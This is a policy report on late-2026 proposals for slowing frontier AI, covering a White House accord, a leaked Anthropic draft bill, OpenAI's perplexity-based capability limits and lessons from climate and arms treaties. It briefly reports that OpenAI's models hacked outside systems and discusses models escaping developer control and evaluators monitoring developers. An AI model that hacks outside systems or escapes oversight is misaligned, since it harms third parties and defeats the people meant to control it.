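- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

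Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its competitors did, but the other two steps depended on competitors and governments. Amodei warned that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which competitors hold back their products.

He also argued that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is the usual argument for a level playing field. He wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips for a similar reason.

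According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the general call for a slower pace within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and officials in Washington called it a hoax. Endorsing the call did not commit the other developers to any particular pace, because nobody had yet said how slow it should be.

### The White House accord

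On 29 September President Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign an agreement on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is a voluntary pledge, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including companies' internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures are ways to check how a company behaves. They don't cap what a model may do or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

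The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the signers and the government interpreted it differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu thought Sacks treated the matter as settled. Like the self-restraint that Maxwell and colleagues modelled, the accord could reduce the demand for a law, even if some signers wanted one.

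Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although they had resisted stricter rules. Their signatures may not reflect a change of policy, because the accord required little of them and refusing would have been awkward at the time. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Anthropic drafts a law

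The draft bill that Anthropic was showing to a few congressional offices would have gone much further than the accord. Politico published the 37-page text on 16 October. It never mentions Anthropic, and Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, treated its authorship as unconfirmed. However, a company spokesperson had acknowledged the draft, saying it put into legal form the framework that Anthropic had promoted since June, which included a government power to block dangerous models (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

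The draft was unfinished. Its findings section was empty, and several penalties were blank or in brackets. But it specified which models it would cover and how the government could stop one.

The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting later fine-tuning, which is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

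To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend it for an initial 45 days. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

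Some invented cases show how narrow this power would be:

| What Commerce believes | Could the court block the model? |
|---|---|
| The model is about to help someone release a germ that could seriously injure 200 people | Yes, if Commerce proves it |
| Hackers are about to use the model in an attack that would do $400 million in damage and hurt nobody | No, the damage is too small |
| The model's faulty financial advice will soon cost investors $3 billion | No, the harm has the wrong cause |
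| The model might escape its developer's control in a year or two | Probably not, because the risk is not imminent |

The draft would also preempt state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for these models. States could keep their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

### What the critics said

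Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would need a licence, but under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and the companies they assessed could pay them. The draft would forbid payments that depended on the result, but evaluators would still have an interest in being hired again. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could do little if this happened, because the draft would not let it set standards for evaluators.

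Critics also thought the court procedure favoured the developer. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make blocking a model harder than it already was.

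The preemption clause made these weaknesses worse. If a federal law displaces state rules and does not let the regulator tighten the federal rules, only Congress can respond when models become more dangerous. Hashim considered this indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year.

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, and its lower compute threshold would cover more models. But the draft could rarely stop a model, so it would mainly be a disclosure law.

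### How Anthropic replied

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's statement and disputes most of it.

Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. But some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't constrain regulation, so a company that wanted a law had to make some concession to them.

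Cimino defended the use of a court because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it. He compared the procedure to emergency orders in occupational safety, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody could use the power. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison undermined Cimino's case. Under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice of the hearing. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take a dangerous model offline first and argue afterwards.

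Cimino said Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

After the June order against two of its models, Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions, and a right to a hearing would have helped it then. But the draft went further, because it would have kept the model in use until Commerce had won its case. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Placing the burden on those who want to act works much less well against a fast-spreading cyberattack than in a situation where delay does little harm.

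### OpenAI proposes limits relative to people

On 30 November Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but their two main principles were that there should be limits on how far superintelligent AI surpasses human abilities, and that these limits should change over time. To pass each successive threshold, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

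The proposal would limit capability, whereas most earlier proposals dealt with disclosure, tests or how much computation developers used. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as a limit that AI laboratories would agree on among themselves. A company that met the safety requirement could move on to the next threshold, so the limit would rise in stages rather than stay fixed. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

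That criticism goes too far, because a developer that couldn't meet the safeguard requirement would have to stop. But the rule's strength would depend on who judged the safeguards. If each company judged its own, the rule would resemble the EU code's safety chapter without the regulator's review.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggested perplexity as one measure of capability, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or part of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and *N* is the number of pieces, then

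perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Suppose a model gives the correct words in a four-word passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is 2.83, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 1.58. Because lower perplexity is better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

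Such a measure is attractive to a regulator because anyone with access to the model can calculate it from a fixed set of texts, without grading essays or computer programs. It also gives a continuous score, while many tests stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. However, two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same texts and count the pieces in the same way. A model trained on the test passages would also score misleadingly well.

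Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising tasks and being rewarded for success.

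The last objection is the most serious for a binding limit. A company could leave its model's text prediction at the permitted level and then train the model to write software or carry out cyberattacks. Its text prediction score might barely change, or even get worse, while the model became more dangerous.

Gaming the test could be very simple. If the minimum allowed perplexity were 1.9, the developer of the better model above, which has a perplexity of 1.58, could reduce all of the model's probabilities by a fifth and spread the remainder thinly over the whole vocabulary. The correct words would then get about 0.64, 0.4, 0.64 and 0.4, and the perplexity would rise to 1.98. The model would pass, but it would rank the words in nearly the same order and could give almost the same answers. Inspectors who could examine the software would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be harder to find.

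Kaplan's objections don't depend on his working for OpenAI's main rival, though a company may object to a measure because it would score badly on it. Amodei had also given OpenAI credit for proposing the measure. Kaplan objects to relying on perplexity alone, so a limit could still combine it with tests of specific dangerous skills.

### What Kaplan's figures mean for compute thresholds

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models took.

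This could leave a gap in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, which all use a threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but rules that apply to each frontier model could miss some of its most capable ones. A competitor whose models all stayed below the threshold would not be covered at all.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as the EU did and as Anthropic's draft proposed, would solve the problem only for a time. Suppose that a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and that better methods cut this to a fifth every year. After two years it would take 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the lower threshold.

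| When a developer trains the model | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| In two years | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A hard cap on training computation would have the same weakness. It would stop the largest training runs, but developers could still build a better model within the cap each year unless the government kept lowering it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not lower the threshold to keep up.

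Because outsiders' estimates contain errors, a regulator could not reliably tell from public information which models were above the threshold. It would need declarations from developers and a way to check them.

### Amodei asks for stronger federal powers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's article, sets out five principles for a federal law. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to submit to testing, accept embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on automated AI research, and hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

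On several points the essay asks for more than the bill that Anthropic had been circulating two months earlier:

| | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitioned it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What they could block | A model's release or use | Commercial releases, internal use and training |
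| Who would test models | Evaluators who certified themselves | Government agencies or testers they had licensed |
| State safety laws | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States free to go further "in most areas" |

The essay also rejects any weakening of liability, so a company that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei on both liability and state laws, six weeks after condemning the leaked draft.

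Public criticism had probably influenced Anthropic, but the midterm elections may have too, by making a stronger law look more achievable. Strict rules are also easier to ask for in an essay than in a bill. The blocking power Amodei proposed would apply to models that posed an "unacceptable risk", which a statute would have to define. In October Anthropic had set that threshold at more than 50 casualties.

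### A waiting period for automated research

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles. A developer that finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait would give the company and its evaluators time to look for faults before they could carry over to the model's successor.

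Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future ones more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

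According to Parekh, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These steps had a commercial cost, unlike most of AI companies' positions on earlier bills. But Anthropic chose the terms and can end the measures when it likes. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

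Lifland (2026) estimated how much time each step would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The figures below are highly uncertain medians from the group's model, and they assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement in their AI models.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
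|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays are modest partly because research doesn't stop during the wait. Engineers can go on using the previous model, which may be almost as good. Similarly, Lifland's group thought the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. The group suspected this was a slight underestimate.

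Critics who want a full stop found the offer inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagined six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each 14-day wait delayed all progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. With 90-day waits, it would be 540 days, or about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei had said in September would be useful.

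Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks developers and officials will always disagree over whether a particular model is safe enough, and that a cap would involve fewer such judgements. He also believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Amodei continues to call a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

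### Evaluators inside the companies

A waiting period would be hard to enforce from outside because outsiders can't easily see which model a company's researchers are using. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

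These terms resemble managed access at a chemical plant. Evaluators who work in a company's office for months can see much more than chemical inspectors who visit for 96 hours. But the inspectors work for an international agency under a treaty, while the evaluators are there because the companies invited them. The evaluators can report a broken promise but cannot stop a model or impose a fine, and a company could decline to renew the arrangement.

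### The reception in Washington

The Trump administration preferred the voluntary accord. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would not "stifle" AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei was already unpopular with many of Trump's supporters, which made it harder for Republicans to adopt Amodei's proposals.

Prospects for legislation in Congress improved after Democrats won both houses in November. They take control in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development. Trump could still veto a bill. Preemption also remains a problem because the lawmakers Cimino had hoped to win over wanted limits on state regulation, most of which Amodei now opposes.

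OpenAI's article and Amodei's second essay had been public for less than a week by 4 December, and neither was in the form of a bill. The proposals differ widely in how much they specify:

| Proposal | Binding or voluntary | Number named | Enforcer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic (September) | Voluntary | None | None; evaluators can publish reports |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary | Four layers of control | None |
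| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) | Binding if enacted | 10²⁵ operations; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage; 45-day suspension | Commerce Department, through a federal court |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | Agreement among developers | Perplexity suggested as a measure; limits to change over time | Left to the developers' agreement |
| Amodei's federal law (November) | Binding if enacted | Wait of 60 to 90 days | A government agency |
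| Anthropic's own waiting period (November) | Voluntary, as an experiment | 14 days | None |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay (November) | Voluntary | At least six weeks | None |

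## What the earlier cases predict about AI developers and binding limits

By December 2026, AI developers had proposed several limits on their own models, but none had backed a bill that they admitted would stop a model they planned to release. Whether one ever does depends partly on how the limit would affect its earnings. Most research on how earnings shape companies' views of regulation covers climate policy, where there are enough companies to compare.

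### Which companies lobbied for a carbon cap

Kennard (2020) examined which of 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries had lobbied for the American Clean Energy and Security Act. The bill, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it had both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill.

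A cap would have made coal-fired electricity more expensive, which would have hurt some companies more than others. Kennard therefore measured how many of each company's competitors were in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. A company whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average, on either measure, was about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill. For example, if 10 companies in 1,000 would normally have lobbied for it, about 17 would have done so with more exposed competitors. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory of raising rivals' costs.

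Kennard's model shows how large a company's advantage must be. Suppose *N* companies sell the same product and a national rule adds to the costs of *M* of them. A stricter rule raises a company's profit only if

company's added cost per unit ÷ average added cost of its regulated rivals < (M − 1) / N

| Companies in the market | Companies the rule covers | The company gains if its added cost is below this share of its regulated rivals' average |
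|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 83% |

In a market of six companies, a company bound by a rule that covers only three of them needs a very large advantage to gain from the rule. If a treaty extends the rule to all six, a modest advantage is enough. This gives companies another reason to ask for rules that also bind their competitors. However, the model assumes that every company keeps selling, so it applies better to duties that make a product more expensive than to a cap that keeps it off the market.

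Foreign competition also affects how industries see treaties. Genovese (2019) argues that heavy pollution has more influence on an industry's view of a global climate agreement when the industry trades a lot, because such an industry is less able to absorb the cost. *Market responses to global governance* examines European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008, and argues that such companies can profit from international agreements that keep a lenient domestic system in place. An AI company might likewise support a treaty because it expects mild rules to follow.

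### Sincere and strategic support

Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, distinguish sincere from strategic corporate support for regulation. Support is sincere if the rule would benefit the company's business, and strategic if the company would prefer no rule but expects one, and so backs a mild version to avoid a stricter one. They expect strategic support to disappear once the threat of regulation does.

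The evidence comes from case studies of American electricity, oil and car companies between the mid-1990s and 2020. In the debate over the 2009 bill, American Electric Power and Duke Energy, which generated 84% and nearly 70% of their electricity from coal, supported a cap as long as they received generous free permits. Exelon, which was more than 90% nuclear, expected to gain the equivalent of 36% of its operating income. Exelon and another low-carbon utility, PG&E, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to regulating greenhouse gases. Several coal and oil companies that officially supported the cap stayed in associations that worked against it.

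Vormedal and Meckling look at whether a company's position fits its business and whether it takes the same position everywhere. OpenAI does poorly on the second test because it became more favorable to several measures only after they had become law or seemed likely to. Anthropic left the trade association ITI over chip controls, much as Exelon left the Chamber, but the controls cost Anthropic no sales. Its position on safety laws varied more, since its leaked draft bill was much weaker than what its chief executive called for in an essay the following month. By these tests, much of the developers' support looks strategic, although new evidence of danger could also have changed their minds.

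One part of Vormedal and Meckling's theory fits AI badly. They expect companies that want regulation to keep quiet while the government is hostile to it, because they would lose influence and achieve little by speaking up. Yet Anthropic angered White House staff in 2025 by openly fighting the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Either Anthropic expected the politics to change, or it cared about something besides near-term earnings.

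Support can also spread from one company to another. *From Foe to Friend?* (Vormedal 2011) describes a tipping point at which enough leading industries want regulation to push for it together. *A Snowball’s Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press) says that new markets, regulatory threats and uneven playing fields can bring this about. But a tipping point among large companies does not guarantee a law. The House modelled the 2009 bill on a draft by companies and environmental groups, and the bill still failed. The Chamber of Commerce alone spent $145 million on lobbying that year. The AI executives who, within hours, endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace may have started a similar movement, but they committed to much less than the supporters of the 2009 bill had.

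### How industry influences AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These counts show what the experts consider plausible but don't measure how often companies succeed.

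*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can show that companies use a tactic, but it rarely shows whether the tactic changed a law.

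A common theory is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else has. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory on 2,664 comments that companies, universities, individuals and others sent to US agencies about 40 AI policy proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. A university comment of the same length cited 2.4 times as many, and a trade association comment cited 1.7 times as many.

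This is weak support for the theory, at least in public comments. Trade associations also cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so individual companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which other scientists had not yet reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Companies can also influence officials through private meetings and lobbying, which the study did not cover.

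Companies also help produce the research that officials read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. The record since 2023 mostly supports this, because large developers have put more effort into softening rules and replacing state laws than into seeking licences that would exclude smaller companies.

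### Earlier comparisons with arms control and ozone treaties

Several researchers have used older treaties as models for governing AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for rules with inspections and enforcement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of security agreements. The comparison with nuclear accounting works better for chips than for AI models, because inspectors can count chips much as they weigh plutonium, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it.

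*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Critics point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that private companies and other non-state actors play a larger part in AI. Some expect several overlapping institutions instead of one agency. Companies might then be able to look for the mildest regulator.

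*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty language and suggests leaving some details to later agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections. The nuclear industry won most of its concessions in those later talks. Companies that could not stop an AI treaty would therefore have another chance to weaken it when the remaining details were negotiated.

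Other comparisons deal with states that might stay out of a treaty or leave it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. It describes a proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, similar to the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has withdrawn from the ozone treaties, though their terms allow it after four years. By the time a state could have left, its companies had usually begun to invest in substitutes. An AI company under a cap might instead be waiting to resume training, which would make leaving more tempting for its state.

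### Six conditions for industry support

The historical cases suggest that companies are more likely to support a limit when they have something else to sell, earn little from the restricted product, and have few competitors to coordinate with. A threat of worse domestic rules, penalties for countries that stay out of the agreement, and inspections that protect secrets also help.

A score of 1 means a condition held, 0.5 means it partly held and 0 means it did not. "Something else to sell" includes products that the limit does not cover, because the chemical and nuclear treaties allowed civil products to stay on the market. The scores are for the American gas makers of 1925, the established drug makers of 1931, West German and Japanese nuclear firms, DuPont in 1986, large American chemical companies, coal and oil companies, American drug companies, Honeywell and Chemours, and plastics makers.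 The scores in the AI column are based on how OpenAI, Anthropic and similar developers would view a binding cap on capability or training compute.

| Condition | Gas | Narcotics | Nuclear | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Kyoto | Biological weapons | HFCs | Plastics | AI | Reason for the AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something else to sell | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | They could sell models below the cap but have no substitute for better ones |
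| Small share of revenue | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, though not of Google or Meta |
| Few producers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Few companies lead, but Chinese and open-weight developers would have to comply too |
| Threat of worse domestic rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | States require disclosure and audits, but none has threatened a cap |
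| Penalties for outsiders | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | There is no treaty, and US chip controls don't depend on joining one |
| Inspection that protects secrets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Evaluators accept redactions, but a stolen model is easy to copy |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **5.5** | **4** | **1** | **2** | **5** | **0.5** | **2** | |
| **What firms did** | Opposed | Bargained | Bargained | Supported | Supported | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Opposed | | |

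AI has the same total score as the biological weapons protocol, and every limit that firms supported scored at least twice as high. This suggests that the leading developers would resist or try to soften a hard cap if Congress or a group of governments proposed one today.

The totals are only a rough guide, and the scores for individual conditions are more informative. Anyone who scores the old cases already knows how they ended, and adding up the scores treats every condition as equally important. Four of the AI scores are halves, so the total would be 4, the same as for chemical weapons, if all four were rounded up, and 0 if they were rounded down.

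Governments could change some of these conditions by threatening stricter domestic rules, restricting trade with countries outside a treaty, and testing inspection methods inside AI companies until those methods reliably protected secrets. If all three succeeded, AI's total would rise from 2 to 4. Governments can do little about how much OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling models.

The threat of domestic regulation is growing, but so far it mainly concerns outside checks. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve organisations that evaluate AI but does not require anyone to use them. The same paper cites a poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory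 independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Legislators who wanted a stricter law would therefore have public support, though people who favour safety standards may not favour a cap.

### Predictions for each type of company

The predictions below run to the end of 2028. Each names an observation that would show it to be wrong.

| Companies | Prediction | What would refute it | Record of 2023–2026 |
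|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | They will back compulsory federal evaluations before a hard cap on capability or compute | Two of them endorse a bill with a hard cap before Congress requires evaluations | Fits so far |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | In return for strict federal duties, they will ask Congress to preempt state safety laws | Two of them endorse a strict federal bill that leaves state safety laws in force | Mixed |
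| Meta, xAI and other followers | They will object less to a waiting period for the most advanced models than to yearly audits of their own | One of them accepts the audits but opposes the waiting period | Too little evidence |
| Open-weight developers | They will oppose any duty to withdraw or shut down a model after releasing it | A large open-weight developer endorses such a duty | Fits so far |
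| Chip makers | They will oppose caps on training compute and compulsory location checks | Nvidia endorses either | Fits for location checks; untested for training caps |
| Cloud firms | They will accept a duty to report customers' largest training runs before a cap on the computing power they rent out | Amazon, Microsoft or Google endorses such a cap while opposing the reporting duty | Untested |
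| Chinese developers | They will reject a limit that preserves the American lead, and ask for access to chips in return for accepting one | A leading Chinese developer endorses a limit while US chip controls remain in place | Untested |

Leading developers already employ people to test their models, so compulsory evaluations would add relatively little to their costs, whereas a cap could keep their most valuable future product off the market. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, asked for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Anthropic's draft bill contained evaluation duties but not everything Amodei had proposed in his essay on pacing. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said some of those ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

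The second prediction depends on what companies want from Congress. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that state AI laws generally stay in force unless Congress overrides them, despite an executive order of December 2025. Companies that want one national rule therefore need a federal bill, and legislators can demand safety duties in exchange. The draft that Anthropic circulated in October fits this pattern. Amodei's November essay does not, because it would leave states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic and another leading developer endorse a bill that leaves states this freedom, the prediction will have failed.

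**Followers** have more to gain from a waiting period for models that advance the frontier than from audits. The waiting period would hold the leaders back while followers caught up, but an audit costs a company money even if its models are behind the leaders'. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, when his company xAI was still young, while Meta opposed it. Musk's support could fit this pattern, but he had warned about dangerous AI long before founding xAI, and the bill included audits as well as a ban on releasing dangerous models.

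**Open-weight developers** can stop offering a model for download but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a duty to shut a model down after release would in effect ban publishing it. Meta's opposition to SB 1047, which required a way to shut models down, and the AI Alliance's objection to the original RAISE Act both fit the prediction, although these bills also contained other duties the companies disliked.

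**Chip makers** would lose sales under any cap that reduced the amount of training. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products instead of AI itself (Stanciuc 2026, *Regulate the products*). Huang also wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). A cap would also hurt Nvidia as an investor, because the company put nearly $100 billion into other AI businesses over five years (EconoTimes, *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety*). In the interview covered by the EconoTimes article, Huang supported talks between the United States and China on AI safety. Talks would not hurt Nvidia's business, and better relations might help it sell chips in China.

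**Cloud firms** rent out computing power, so a cap would reduce what they could sell. Reporting large training runs would cost them less because they already keep records of what customers use. Their interests are harder to separate from AI developers' interests than chip makers' are, since Google develops frontier models itself and others have invested in companies that do. A cloud firm might oppose a cap mainly to protect its own models.

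**Chinese developers** would be in a similar position to Japan's drug makers in 1931, whose government rejected quotas based on past exports. A cap at the current frontier would not formally favour anyone, but chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to reach it. A later deadline, like the one the ozone treaties gave developing countries, would probably be worth less to them than more chips. The Chinese government would also decide what these companies could say in public, so their statements may be weak evidence of what they want.

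### Objections to predicting from these cases

Nine cases are too few to support a statistical rule. They also cover only limits that governments took seriously enough to negotiate, which leaves out any that firms stopped before talks began. The sample is not all successes, though. Drug makers never got their quotas, the United States rejected the biological protocol and the Kyoto Protocol, and governments are still arguing about plastics. Comparisons within cases also help. DuPont and ICI had similar science and substitutes but faced different domestic threats, and they took different positions. Kennard's evidence from thousands of companies is consistent with this comparison, though it comes from one bill in one country. None of this makes up for the missing cases, and if companies often stop limits early, the nine cases understate their power.

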